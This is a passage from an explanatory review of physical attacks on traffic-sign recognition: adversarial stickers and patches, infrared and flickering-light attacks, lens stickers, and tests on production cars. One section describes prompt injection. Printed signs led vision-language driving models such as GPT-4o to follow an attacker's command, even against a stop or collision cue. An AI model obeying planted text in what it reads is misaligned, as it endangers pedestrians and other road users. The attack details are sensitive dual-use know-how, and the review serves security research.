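This answered the objection of the previous October, since stickers on a real sign could defeat a detector in most frames. But filming started only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign, when a car approaching at 50 km/h should already be braking, as it would cover that distance in about two thirds of a second. Faster R-CNN also ran with its default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign that it scored at 70% counted as hidden. Chen and colleagues had used a threshold of 30%, which makes a sign harder to hide. Without results for an ordinary sign in the same videos, readers cannot tell how many of the misses the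 stickers caused.

In preliminary tests of an appearing attack, the team put several copies of a sticker on an office wall and a cupboard. From within 10 feet, YOLO v2 detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### Longer range and wider angles

Zhao and colleagues aimed to attack detectors from the distances at which a car has to decide how to respond to a sign. They cited a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h and tested their attacks at distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. To hide a sign from the detector, they used patches that covered 20% to 25% of the sign.

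Two changes to the optimisation made the patches more robust. Computing them on realistic scenes, with the sign on its pole beside a road, raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53% over distances of 5 to 25 metres straight ahead. Disturbing the network's intermediate layers as well as its final scores, so that less of the stop sign's usual signal reached the output, added another 7 percentage points. Appearing attacks used one pattern inside another. The whole poster fools the detector from far away, where it looks small to the camera, and the centre alone fools it close up.

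The hiding patches worked better from farther away, succeeding in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a nearby sign gives the detector more detail to recognise. The posters used in the appearing attacks worked best close up, with a success rate of over 98% at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. In sunshine, reflections sharply reduced their success beyond 15 metres.

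The team then drove past the sign and the poster with a phone camera, starting 25 metres away.

| Attack and speed | Straight road | Left turn at a crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

Speed made little difference within this range. But a passenger kept the camera pointed at the sign, which a fixed windscreen camera would not do on a turn. The detector processed the recordings afterwards, so no car acted on the result.

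Repeating such experiments can give quite different numbers. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three attacks with the original detectors and distances. The RP2 stickers for detectors had a success rate of 60.5%, close to the reported 63.5%. FTE, a 2022 method with both hiding and appearing versions, reached 98.7%, compared with 98.8% originally. But the rate for Zhao and colleagues' patch rose from 60.5% to 84.5%. If a change of team, printer and weather can move a result by 24 points, smaller differences between published attacks are weak evidence that one works better than another.

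### Pasting patches into photographs

Outdoor tests are slow, so researchers often paste patterns into stored pictures instead. This can greatly exaggerate how well an attack works. When Lu and colleagues pasted their first pattern into video frames, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames. When they printed the same pattern, it detected the sign in 121 of 185. Even Zhao and colleagues' patches, computed on realistic road scenes, hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 73% of digital outdoor pictures but only 53% of filmed frames.

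The REAP benchmark, which Hingun and colleagues introduced in 2023, narrows this gap by rendering patches onto signs in real road photographs and matching each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. Attacks succeeded less often there than in simpler simulations, so a high success rate with crudely pasted patches is weak evidence that an attack will work on a road.

### Attacks on detectors the attacker has not seen

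An attacker without access to a car's software depends on transfer. Chen and colleagues photographed their three signs from 15 positions and ran the photographs through seven other detectors. Six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted version, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" version transferred better. Three detectors missed it in at least 11 photographs, although the other four mostly recognised it.

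How well an attack transfers to other detectors also depends on the substitute model. Patches that Zhao and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those computed on YOLO v3 mostly did so in less than 20%. Attacks that make a false sign appear transferred much better from YOLO v3, succeeding in 47% to 56% of frames on three of the other detectors. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, missed the real sign in only 9% of outdoor frames but reported the false one in 56%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it is unusually sensitive to stop signs, which would explain both results. A carmaker that lowers the detection threshold to make real signs harder to hide may therefore also make false ones easier to plant.

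More recently, researchers have optimised a single patch against several detectors at once, hoping to exploit weaknesses the detectors share. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each during the process. They also blanked out random parts of the patch so that its effect would not depend on a few pixels.

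They measured an attack's success by how much it lowered mean average precision, a score that combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. The table shows the scores on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a patch pasted onto each object.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
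| Earlier patch, computed on YOLOv5 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' patch | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

Using two models to compute the patch gives a modest gain. On SSD, the only one of the three detectors not used to compute it, the score was about 25 points lower than with the grey patch and 5 points lower than with the earlier attack. Other combinations support this result. When Zhu and colleagues left out YOLOv5 instead, it scored 28%, and when they left out Faster R-CNN, it scored 34%.

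None of this was a test on road signs. The training pictures came from INRIA, a different image set, and the score averages over all kinds of object. The researchers put patches on trucks in a driving simulator, and in the physical tests they photographed printed patches on vehicles and near people. They describe the physical attacks as highly successful but give only example pictures, with no success rates. The paper is therefore evidence that patches can transfer between detectors in digital tests, but how often such a patch would hide a stop sign from a moving car remains unknown.

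### Why an average over frames can mislead

Nearly all of these studies report the share of frames in which the attack worked. That number depends on where filming starts and on how well the detector performs without an attack. YOLO missed 72% of Lu and colleagues' unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack with no effect could have been reported as having a 72% hiding rate at that distance.

The order of the failures matters as well, because attacks with the same success rate can leave a car different amounts of time to react. At 30 km/h, a car covers the last 25 metres before a sign in three seconds, or about 90 frames at 30 frames per second. A hiding attack that works 72% of the time leaves the sign visible in about 25 of those frames. If they are the first 25, the car detects the sign while it is still at least 18 metres away. If they are the last 25, the car first detects the sign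 with 7 metres left, less than a second before reaching it.

In practice, successes come in runs. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the best stretch of 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds. Outdoors, most of their patch styles hid the sign from YOLO v3 in more than 93% of the frames in that stretch, including one that hid it in only 53% of frames over the whole video. A majority vote across frames, which Lu and colleagues had expected to protect the car, would fail throughout those three seconds.

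Wang and colleagues point out that if a car remembers signs, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Zhao and colleagues' patches hid the sign in 89% of frames between 25 and 20 metres away. At 30 km/h a car covers that stretch in about 18 frames, so its detector would still detect the sign in about two of them. If one detection is enough to store a sign, the hiding attack would fail, whereas a poster that fooled the detector in only those two frames would put a false stop sign in the car's memory.

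## Attacks that use light or added text instead of altering the sign

A sticker or poster stays at the roadside, where anyone can see and report it, so some researchers have looked for attacks that leave the sign's surface alone. Light falling on a sign can change how it looks to a camera. Other attacks use flickering light or a sticker on the lens to interfere with how the camera records the scene. Written words can mislead some experimental driving systems even when the camera records everything correctly, because the model that chooses the vehicle's actions may treat the words as instructions.

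### Shadows and projected images

How bright a sign looks to a camera depends on its paint and on the light that reaches it. If $r$ is the fraction of light that the paint reflects, $A$ the ordinary light on the sign and $P$ the light that a projector adds, the brightness is proportional to

$$r\,(A + P).$$

A projector that adds 500 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) doubles the brightness of a sign lit by 500 lux at dusk. In direct sunlight of 100,000 lux, it adds 0.5%, which is probably too little to matter. Shadows, by contrast, are strongest in direct sun because they block part of $A$. They can darken red paint but cannot make it look white.

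Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, point out that earlier attacks with shadows and projected light were visible to people and worked only in particular lighting. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested darkened areas in stored images, not real shadows. On a road, a shadow would move across the sign with the sun, so a shape that works at noon may fail an hour later.

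### Infrared light that only the camera records

People cannot see light with a wavelength beyond about 780 nanometres, but camera sensors respond to some of it. Most cameras have a filter that blocks this near-infrared light, but some vehicle cameras lack it so that they work better at night. In their images, an infrared spot on a sign appears purple or magenta, because the colour filters over the sensor's pixels let some infrared through.

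Carmakers seldom disclose which cameras lack an infrared filter, but Sato and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3 is one car with such cameras. The researchers reflected an infrared laser off real stop signs and speed limit signs to make the software misclassify or miss them. A search program found the position, size and strength of the laser spot that most reduced the score of the correct label. It used the model's labels and scores but not its internal parameters.

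Indoors, with the camera 3 metres away, the optimised spot succeeded every time against all the classifiers and detectors in the main test. The researchers also aimed the laser at random parts of the signs, a comparison that many sticker studies lack. Random spots almost never worked on the stop sign, but on the speed limit sign they succeeded in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

In the outdoor test, a car with a camera behind the windscreen drove towards the sign from 12 metres away. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, by each classifier's training dataset.

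| Sign and training set | Night, 5 km/h | Night, 13 km/h | Day, 5 km/h | Day, 13 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, GTSRB | 99% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Stop sign, ARTS | 100% | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Speed limit sign, LISA | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit sign, ARTS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The highest speed, 13 km/h, is slower than most cyclists ride, but the researchers could not safely go faster at their test site. The "day" tests were also dim, averaging 982 lux, about 1% of direct sunlight. Even so, the laser had to be 1.5 metres from the sign, half the distance used at night. In a separate test on the speed limit sign, the attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres away, but its success rate fell to zero beyond that.

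The stop sign was harder to attack than the speed limit sign. Its spot, computed for a room at 100 lux, became much less effective above 230 lux, while the one on the speed limit sign still worked at 300 lux. Sato and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since a purple spot stands out more on white than on red. Spots computed on one type of classifier fooled other types in all six combinations for the speed limit sign, but in only one of six for the stop sign. The detector YOLOv3 missed the stop sign from 6 metres, the distance used to compute the spot, but found it from 4, 5 and 7 metres. Sato and colleagues cropped the signs for the classifiers by hand, as Eykholt and colleagues had done, which probably helped the attack.

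More recently, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns without a laser and made classifiers output a label of the attacker's choice. They report that the attack costs less than $50 and succeeds more often than earlier infrared attacks in bright light and at various distances and angles.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, instead placed a small spinning display of infrared lights in front of the sign. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely when a particular car approaches. The researchers filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign indoors with a stationary camera that had no infrared filter. Their most detailed results are for two networks trained on GTSRB. The table gives the share of frames each network misclassified when the 30 cm wide display showed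 a full circle.

| Sign and network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h sign, ConvNeXt | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off and the display still spinning, both networks classified every frame correctly, so the light caused the errors, not the object in front of the sign. The attack on the 30 km/h sign mostly failed at 5 metres. A car would therefore read the limit correctly just before it began to apply, which may be soon enough for a speed limit. But a car that first read a stop sign correctly at 5 metres would have little distance left to stop.

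The display draws its pattern one strip at a time as it turns, so the camera must keep each exposure going for at least one full turn. If the display makes $f$ turns per second, the exposure time must satisfy

$$t_{\text{exp}} \geq \frac{1}{f}.$$

At 50 turns per second, that is 1/50 of a second. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, and Kühr and colleagues could not test the attack in those conditions. At night under car headlights, the full circle worked at least as well on the stop sign as it had indoors. A pattern of two wedges on the stop sign fooled ConvNeXt in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres, because the exposure was too short to capture the shape cleanly.

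Kühr and colleagues did not test the attack on a moving vehicle. They describe the display as stealthy because people cannot see its light and can see through the spinning blades. But drivers might notice a motorised device on a stop sign, particularly in daylight, when the attack does not work.

### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Most vehicle cameras have a rolling shutter, so each row of the image starts its exposure slightly later than the row above. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can be on while one row collects light and off for another, which puts coloured stripes across the sign in the image. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, an attack that uses this effect.

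For one colour, the brightness of row $v$ is proportional to

$$\int_{v\,t_{\text{ro}}}^{v\,t_{\text{ro}}+t_{\text{exp}}} \big(\alpha + \beta f(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ordinary light, $\beta$ is the lamp's full strength and $f(t)$ is the fraction of that strength at time $t$. The delay between one row and the next, $t_{\text{ro}}$, was 30 millionths of a second in the camera they used. The attacker can brighten some rows more than others by changing $f(t)$ within a single frame.

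The exposure time, $t_{\text{exp}}$, limits how sharp the stripes can be. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, about 33 neighbouring rows collect light at any moment, so an edge between two stripes blurs across that many rows. A sign 75 cm high at a distance of 20 metres covers about 150 rows in this camera's image, enough for a few distinct stripes. The table compares this blur with Guo and colleagues' results on a one-tenth-scale model road.

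| Exposure time | Rows an edge blurs across | Attack with a chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 s | 33 | Worked at every distance tested |
| 1/500 s | 67 | Worked up to the equivalent of 17.5 m |
| 1/250 s | 133 | Failed at every distance |

GhostStripe needs short exposures, while the spinning infrared display needs long ones. Cameras use short exposures in daylight, but very strong daylight drowns out GhostStripe's lamp. Guo and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the surroundings got brighter, and suggested that an attacker would have to avoid signs in direct sunlight.

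The stripes also drift through the image unless the lamp's flicker is synchronized with the camera's frame rate, and the sign grows and moves in the image as the car approaches. The labels then change from frame to frame, which a system that compares several frames could detect. GhostStripe tracks the car's position and adjusts the flicker to keep the stripes on the sign.

The team tested GhostStripe on a real road on partly cloudy days, with a car driving towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h. The whole sign was in the camera's view from 32 metres down to 10. A detector accurately found and cropped the sign despite the stripes, and a classifier trained on GTSRB labelled it. Random flicker almost never caused an error. Optimised flicker without the timing adjustments caused a wrong label in 54.5% of frames on average, and GhostStripe raised this to 81.5%. The median was 96.8%, so the attack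 must have been much less successful in some runs than in the typical one. The paper's headline figure of 94% comes from the best run.

Those rates are for an attacker with white-box access to the classifier. When the attacker could only submit images and see the results, the average fell to 73.4%. In both cases the attacker could not choose which wrong label the classifier gave, and the most common wrong label appeared in about half of the frames.

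To choose the label, the attacker needs to know exactly when the camera begins each frame. Guo and colleagues got this timing from a sensor attached to the camera's wiring, which requires access to the car beforehand. Their attack then made the system classify the stop sign as a "priority road" sign in 83.2% of frames on average. A car acting on this label would drive as if crossing traffic had to give way.

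This version misled the classifier in over 97% of frames within 25 metres of the sign, but in only 77.6% when the sign first came into view. Tests at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h showed no clear effect of speed. Guo and colleagues expect that the tracking system would need to respond more quickly to attack much faster cars. The attack works on only one car at a time, and the attacker needs the specifications of that car's camera.

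Some signs were harder to attack than others. With the car standing still 16 metres away, the version of the attack that needs no access to the car fooled the classifier on the yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had white-box access to the classifier, and in none otherwise. The sign's triangular shape probably made it harder to attack, since stripes can change a sign's colours but not its outline.

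Other attacks shine light straight into the camera. Guo and colleagues cite a laser attack that exploits the camera's rolling shutter and made detectors miss up to 75% of objects. But the attacker has to keep the beam on the lens of a moving car's camera, which is much harder than lighting a stationary sign.

### Stickers on the lens

A mostly transparent sticker with small coloured dots, placed on the camera lens, would affect every sign the car passes. The camera focuses on the distant road, so each dot appears as a large, faint blur. An attacker can choose the dots' colours and positions but cannot draw fine patterns with them. The blur also stays in one place in the image while the sign moves and grows, so the same dots would have to work for many sign positions and sizes.

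The attacker has to touch the car to attach the sticker. On many cars the camera sits behind the windscreen, so the attacker would have to get inside or put the sticker on the outside of the glass, where wipers and rain could remove it. Someone with that much access could also cover the camera, although the car can detect a blocked camera more easily than a faint tint.

### Written words that a driving model may obey

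Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model instead of a sign classifier. This kind of model takes images and text and answers in text. In DriveLM, for example, the model receives six pictures from around the car, with questions about what is there, what may happen next and what the car should do. Its final answer is a command, such as to brake or turn left.

A model that can read a notice at roadworks can also read one that an attacker has put up. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a notice could change the command the model gives. Unlike in the adversarial examples described so far, the model reads the words correctly, but it wrongly lets them override what the rest of the scene requires. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which text that a system should treat as information works as an instruction.

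A sign with a command on it does not always change the model's decision. In one of the team's examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o still chose to stop for pedestrians when shown a sign reading "Proceed", but chose to drive on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. The researchers therefore searched for wording and appearance together, in two stages.

First, the researchers gave a second language model a description of the driving task, the questions that the target model would receive and a word limit, and asked it to propose short phrases. They tried each phrase in plain, high-contrast colours on several pictures and reported the results to the language model, which then proposed another phrase. This produced a list of at most ten phrases.

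In the second stage, a program tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It sampled many combinations, kept the most successful and drew its next samples mostly from similar ones. Written as a formula, it looked for

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = t_i\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the combination, $g$ pastes the resulting sign into picture $I_i$, $p$ is the question and $t_i$ is the command that the attacker wants. The sum counts the pictures in which the model outputs that command, so a sign that works in only one scene gets a low score.

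DriveLM with GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 81.8% of the time when shown the signs. Burbano and colleagues digitally added the signs to pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings. They defined the correct command as the one DriveLM gave most often in 11 runs without a sign.

Both stages of the search contributed to the attack's success. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the listed phrases in plain colours and 58% for a random phrase from the list in optimised colours.

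The team then printed signs for a small robotic car. A second robot blocked the car's path, so the right command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to keep going. The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted, including for DriveLM pictures that the search had not used. InternVL is a smaller model with public parameters.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
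|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL followed the signs less often, but it also output the attacker's command for a third of the DriveLM pictures with no sign in view. The attack raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it recognises text better. If so, improving text recognition to help cars read genuine signs would also help attackers.

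In the robot test, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In another example, with a real stop sign in view, the model's output changed from stopping to turning left when the attacker's sign was added. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so people nearby may not understand a sign's instruction to the car.

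The robot percentages are based on commands that the models gave for photographs from the robot's camera, not on collisions. For the tests without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that had carried the signs. A blank sign or one with harmless text would have been a better comparison, because it would have isolated the effect of the words. The attacker also knew the system's instructions and could test signs on the target model, which helped considerably.

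Burbano and colleagues did not test any production vehicles. They used general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models may read signs more accurately but also be better at ignoring planted instructions, so the attacks could succeed more or less often on a current system.

### Traces, access and countermeasures

The attacks differ in what an investigator could find afterwards and in how close the attacker must get.

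| Attack | Trace | Access needed | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow or projected image | Visible while it lasts, then none | Near the sign | A map that already lists the sign |
| Infrared light | None that people can see, apart from the device | Up to 25 m from the sign for the laser, on or at the sign for the spinning display | Infrared filter on the camera |
| Flickering light | A lamp that looks ordinary | Lamp near the sign and tracking of the car, plus access to the car to choose the label | Camera that exposes all rows at once |
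| Lens sticker | The sticker | Contact with the car | Inspection, or comparison with another camera |
| Written instruction | A readable sign until someone removes it | Anywhere in the camera's view | Separate check that the command is safe |

An infrared filter is the simplest of these countermeasures, but it removes light that some carmakers want for seeing at night. Software could detect the attack instead. Reflected laser light has a grainy texture, and Sato and colleagues' detector used this to catch 96% of attacks. It also raised a false alarm in 6.7% of cases without an attack, which would be a nuisance in daily driving. Zimmer and colleagues report a score of up to 99% for their detector on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

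Replacing rolling-shutter cameras would stop GhostStripe's stripes but raise costs. Guo and colleagues also suggest exposing the rows in random order, which would scatter the stripes, or adding a second camera with different specifications. The second camera helps only if the car gives its reading enough weight. In Baidu's Apollo driving system, for example, the traffic light software uses one camera as the main source and another as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the main one.

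Written instructions are harder to filter out, because a car that ignored all text would also miss genuine temporary signs and instructions from road workers. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its surroundings. Separate software that rejects any path through a pedestrian, like the path checks Waymo describes, could stop the car from following a sign into an occupied crossing. But it might not block a false instruction to turn left into an empty street.

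## What happened when the attacks were tried on production cars

In most of the road experiments so far, the car only carried a camera, and the researchers' own software processed the video. A test on a production car uses the recognition system its manufacturer installed. Researchers usually cannot see that system's labels or scores, only what appears on the dashboard and how the car moves. Attacks have fooled individual cars in a few such tests, but nearly all of them failed in the test that covered the most car models.

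### Tests on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. They altered speed limit signs so that a car would report a different limit, using only shades of grey that people might take for wear or sun damage.

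The team had no access to the car's software and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on it. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen and photographed them from several angles at 7 to 15 metres. They then ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to compute the designs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of views, and they printed a selection of those.

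Morgulis and colleagues placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert, along with unaltered ones, and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. All of these signs had passed the screening, so a design picked at random from the original 1,500 would probably do much worse. The researchers also counted an attack as a success if it made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, but as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although ignored signs also matter to a driver who relies on the display.

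The best-known test came from the security company McAfee in 2020. Its researchers first used stickers to fool their own classifier, which read signs through a webcam. They then put the stickers on signs and tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose Mobileye EyeQ3 cameras read speed limits. The stickers worked almost immediately on a 35 mph sign. The researchers then replaced the four stickers with one two-inch strip of black tape on the digit 3, and the car's display still showed a limit of 85 mph.

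These cars could also use the displayed limit to set the cruise control. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever after the misreading, the car set 85 mph as its target speed and began to accelerate. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee's account does not support that. The company told reporters that the problem posed no serious risk to motorists, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

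Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras could handle such signs. In what McAfee describes as very limited testing, the tape did not fool a 2020 vehicle with the latest version of the camera. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to fix the older cars. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. Its newest cars at the time of the research did not appear to read speed limit signs at all.

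The tape is a borderline adversarial example, because the researchers had removed most of the computed pattern it came from and because a bar through a 3 makes it look a little more like an 8. Still, many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. The test is valuable because it followed the error from the sign to the car's speed.

### Four car models and three attacks

By 2024 two academic teams had also tried sign attacks on production cars, but each had used a single vehicle model and made one attempt per attack. To find out whether such results apply more widely, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

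The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks and chose the three that had already worked on unfamiliar detectors in physical tests: the RP2 stickers, the patches by Zhao and colleagues (known as SIB, after the paper's title) and FTE from 2022. They computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both. With five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two models, there were 30 combinations.

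The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to recognise even an unaltered one, and drove past at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The researchers repeated every combination three times.

They had to judge success by the display, which does not show what the camera detects from moment to moment. Cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, where the limit starts to apply. An attack on the speed limit sign therefore counted as a success if the limit did not appear at that point. An attack on the stop sign counted as a success if the car did not display the sign before passing it. The table shows how many runs ended with the sign hidden by the attack.

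| Attack and substitute model | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
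| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the other two hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar detectors in the original papers.

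Those original results were a poor guide to which attacks would work on a car. FTE had the highest transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against a production car, yet it failed in all ten combinations here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but it hid the stop sign from Car 2. Wang and colleagues cannot explain why Car 2 was so vulnerable. They suggest the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or carmakers may be slow to adopt newer models.

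An average across all combinations also understates the risk from an attacker who owns the same model as Car 2. That person could try all six stop sign patches and keep the two that work. Someone without access to the car would have to guess both the attack method and the substitute model, because each of the two successful methods failed when the researchers computed the patch on the other substitute.

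Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The true share is probably smaller, because the estimate counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test, and models from the same brand may use different systems.

### Cars that remember a sign

Because the success rate was low, the researchers looked for something in the cars that the experiments on detectors had missed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. If the display began showing a speed limit there, or stopped showing a stop sign, the car had stored both the sign and its position.

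Cars 2, 3 and 4 remembered the sign every time, even when it was shown for only one second and the delay was 60 seconds, but Car 1 never did. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame typically keeps a lost object for at most about 3 seconds, so ordinary tracking cannot explain the result. The memory seems to last until the car passes the sign, although the researchers did not test delays longer than a minute.

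This design, called spatial memorisation, can make a success rate averaged over frames badly misleading. In a presentation of the study, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but against a car with this design it would never hide a sign and would always make a false one appear.

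However, memory cannot fully explain the test results. Car 1 recognised the stop sign despite all six attacks, even though it had no memory in this test. Two of the attacks hid the sign from Car 2 throughout the approach, although that car did have memory. Differences between the cars' detectors must also matter, and may matter more.

### From a rate per frame to a rate per approach

Few laboratories can test on several cars, so Wang and colleagues devised two formulas that estimate how often an attack would fool a car with such a memory. The formulas use success rates measured on ordinary detectors.

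Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector first recognises an unaltered sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. During that time the car travels $vt$ metres, so the approach contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

memory periods. Researchers usually measure an attack over $n$ equal distance segments and report a success rate $f_i$ for each. Every segment then contains $m/n$ memory periods. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, so its system-level success rate is the product

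$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}.$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every memory period, which gives

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,m/n}.$$

Suppose an attack works half the time at every distance and the approach contains five memory periods. Hiding then succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, and appearing with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%. Wang and colleagues describe this gap of 93.8 percentage points as a minimum, but it is the maximum for five periods. The gap narrows when an attack is very strong or very weak. At 90% per period, hiding succeeds 59% of the time and appearing succeeds almost always.

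The researchers printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against the detectors used to compute them. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign. The last row is the average of SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
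| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Mean | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

For example, RP2's six rates multiply to 0.0065. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres per second, so if it needs one second to store a sign, the 30-metre approach lasts 2.24 memory periods. The exponent $m/n$ is 2.24 divided by 6, or 0.37, and SysHA is $0.0065^{0.37}$, about 15%. The result depends heavily on the storage time, which nobody outside the carmakers knows.

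| Time needed to store a sign | Memory periods in 30 m at 30 mph | SysHA for RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 s | 8.9 | 0.05% |

The published 6.6% therefore averages very different cases, and in most of them the attack almost never works. Applying the formula exactly to the same speeds and times gives about 4.9%. The published value is probably higher because Wang and colleagues average the rates of neighbouring segments when one memory period covers several. For two periods of 15 metres each, this averaging gives RP2 a 22% chance of success, compared with 19% from the formula.

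Measuring success at the system level instead of by frames can also change which attack looks stronger. Zhao and colleagues' white-box hiding attack had about three times the frame-level success rate of their appearing attack. At the system level, the estimated success rates were 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. On six detectors that the attacks had not been computed for, the estimates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

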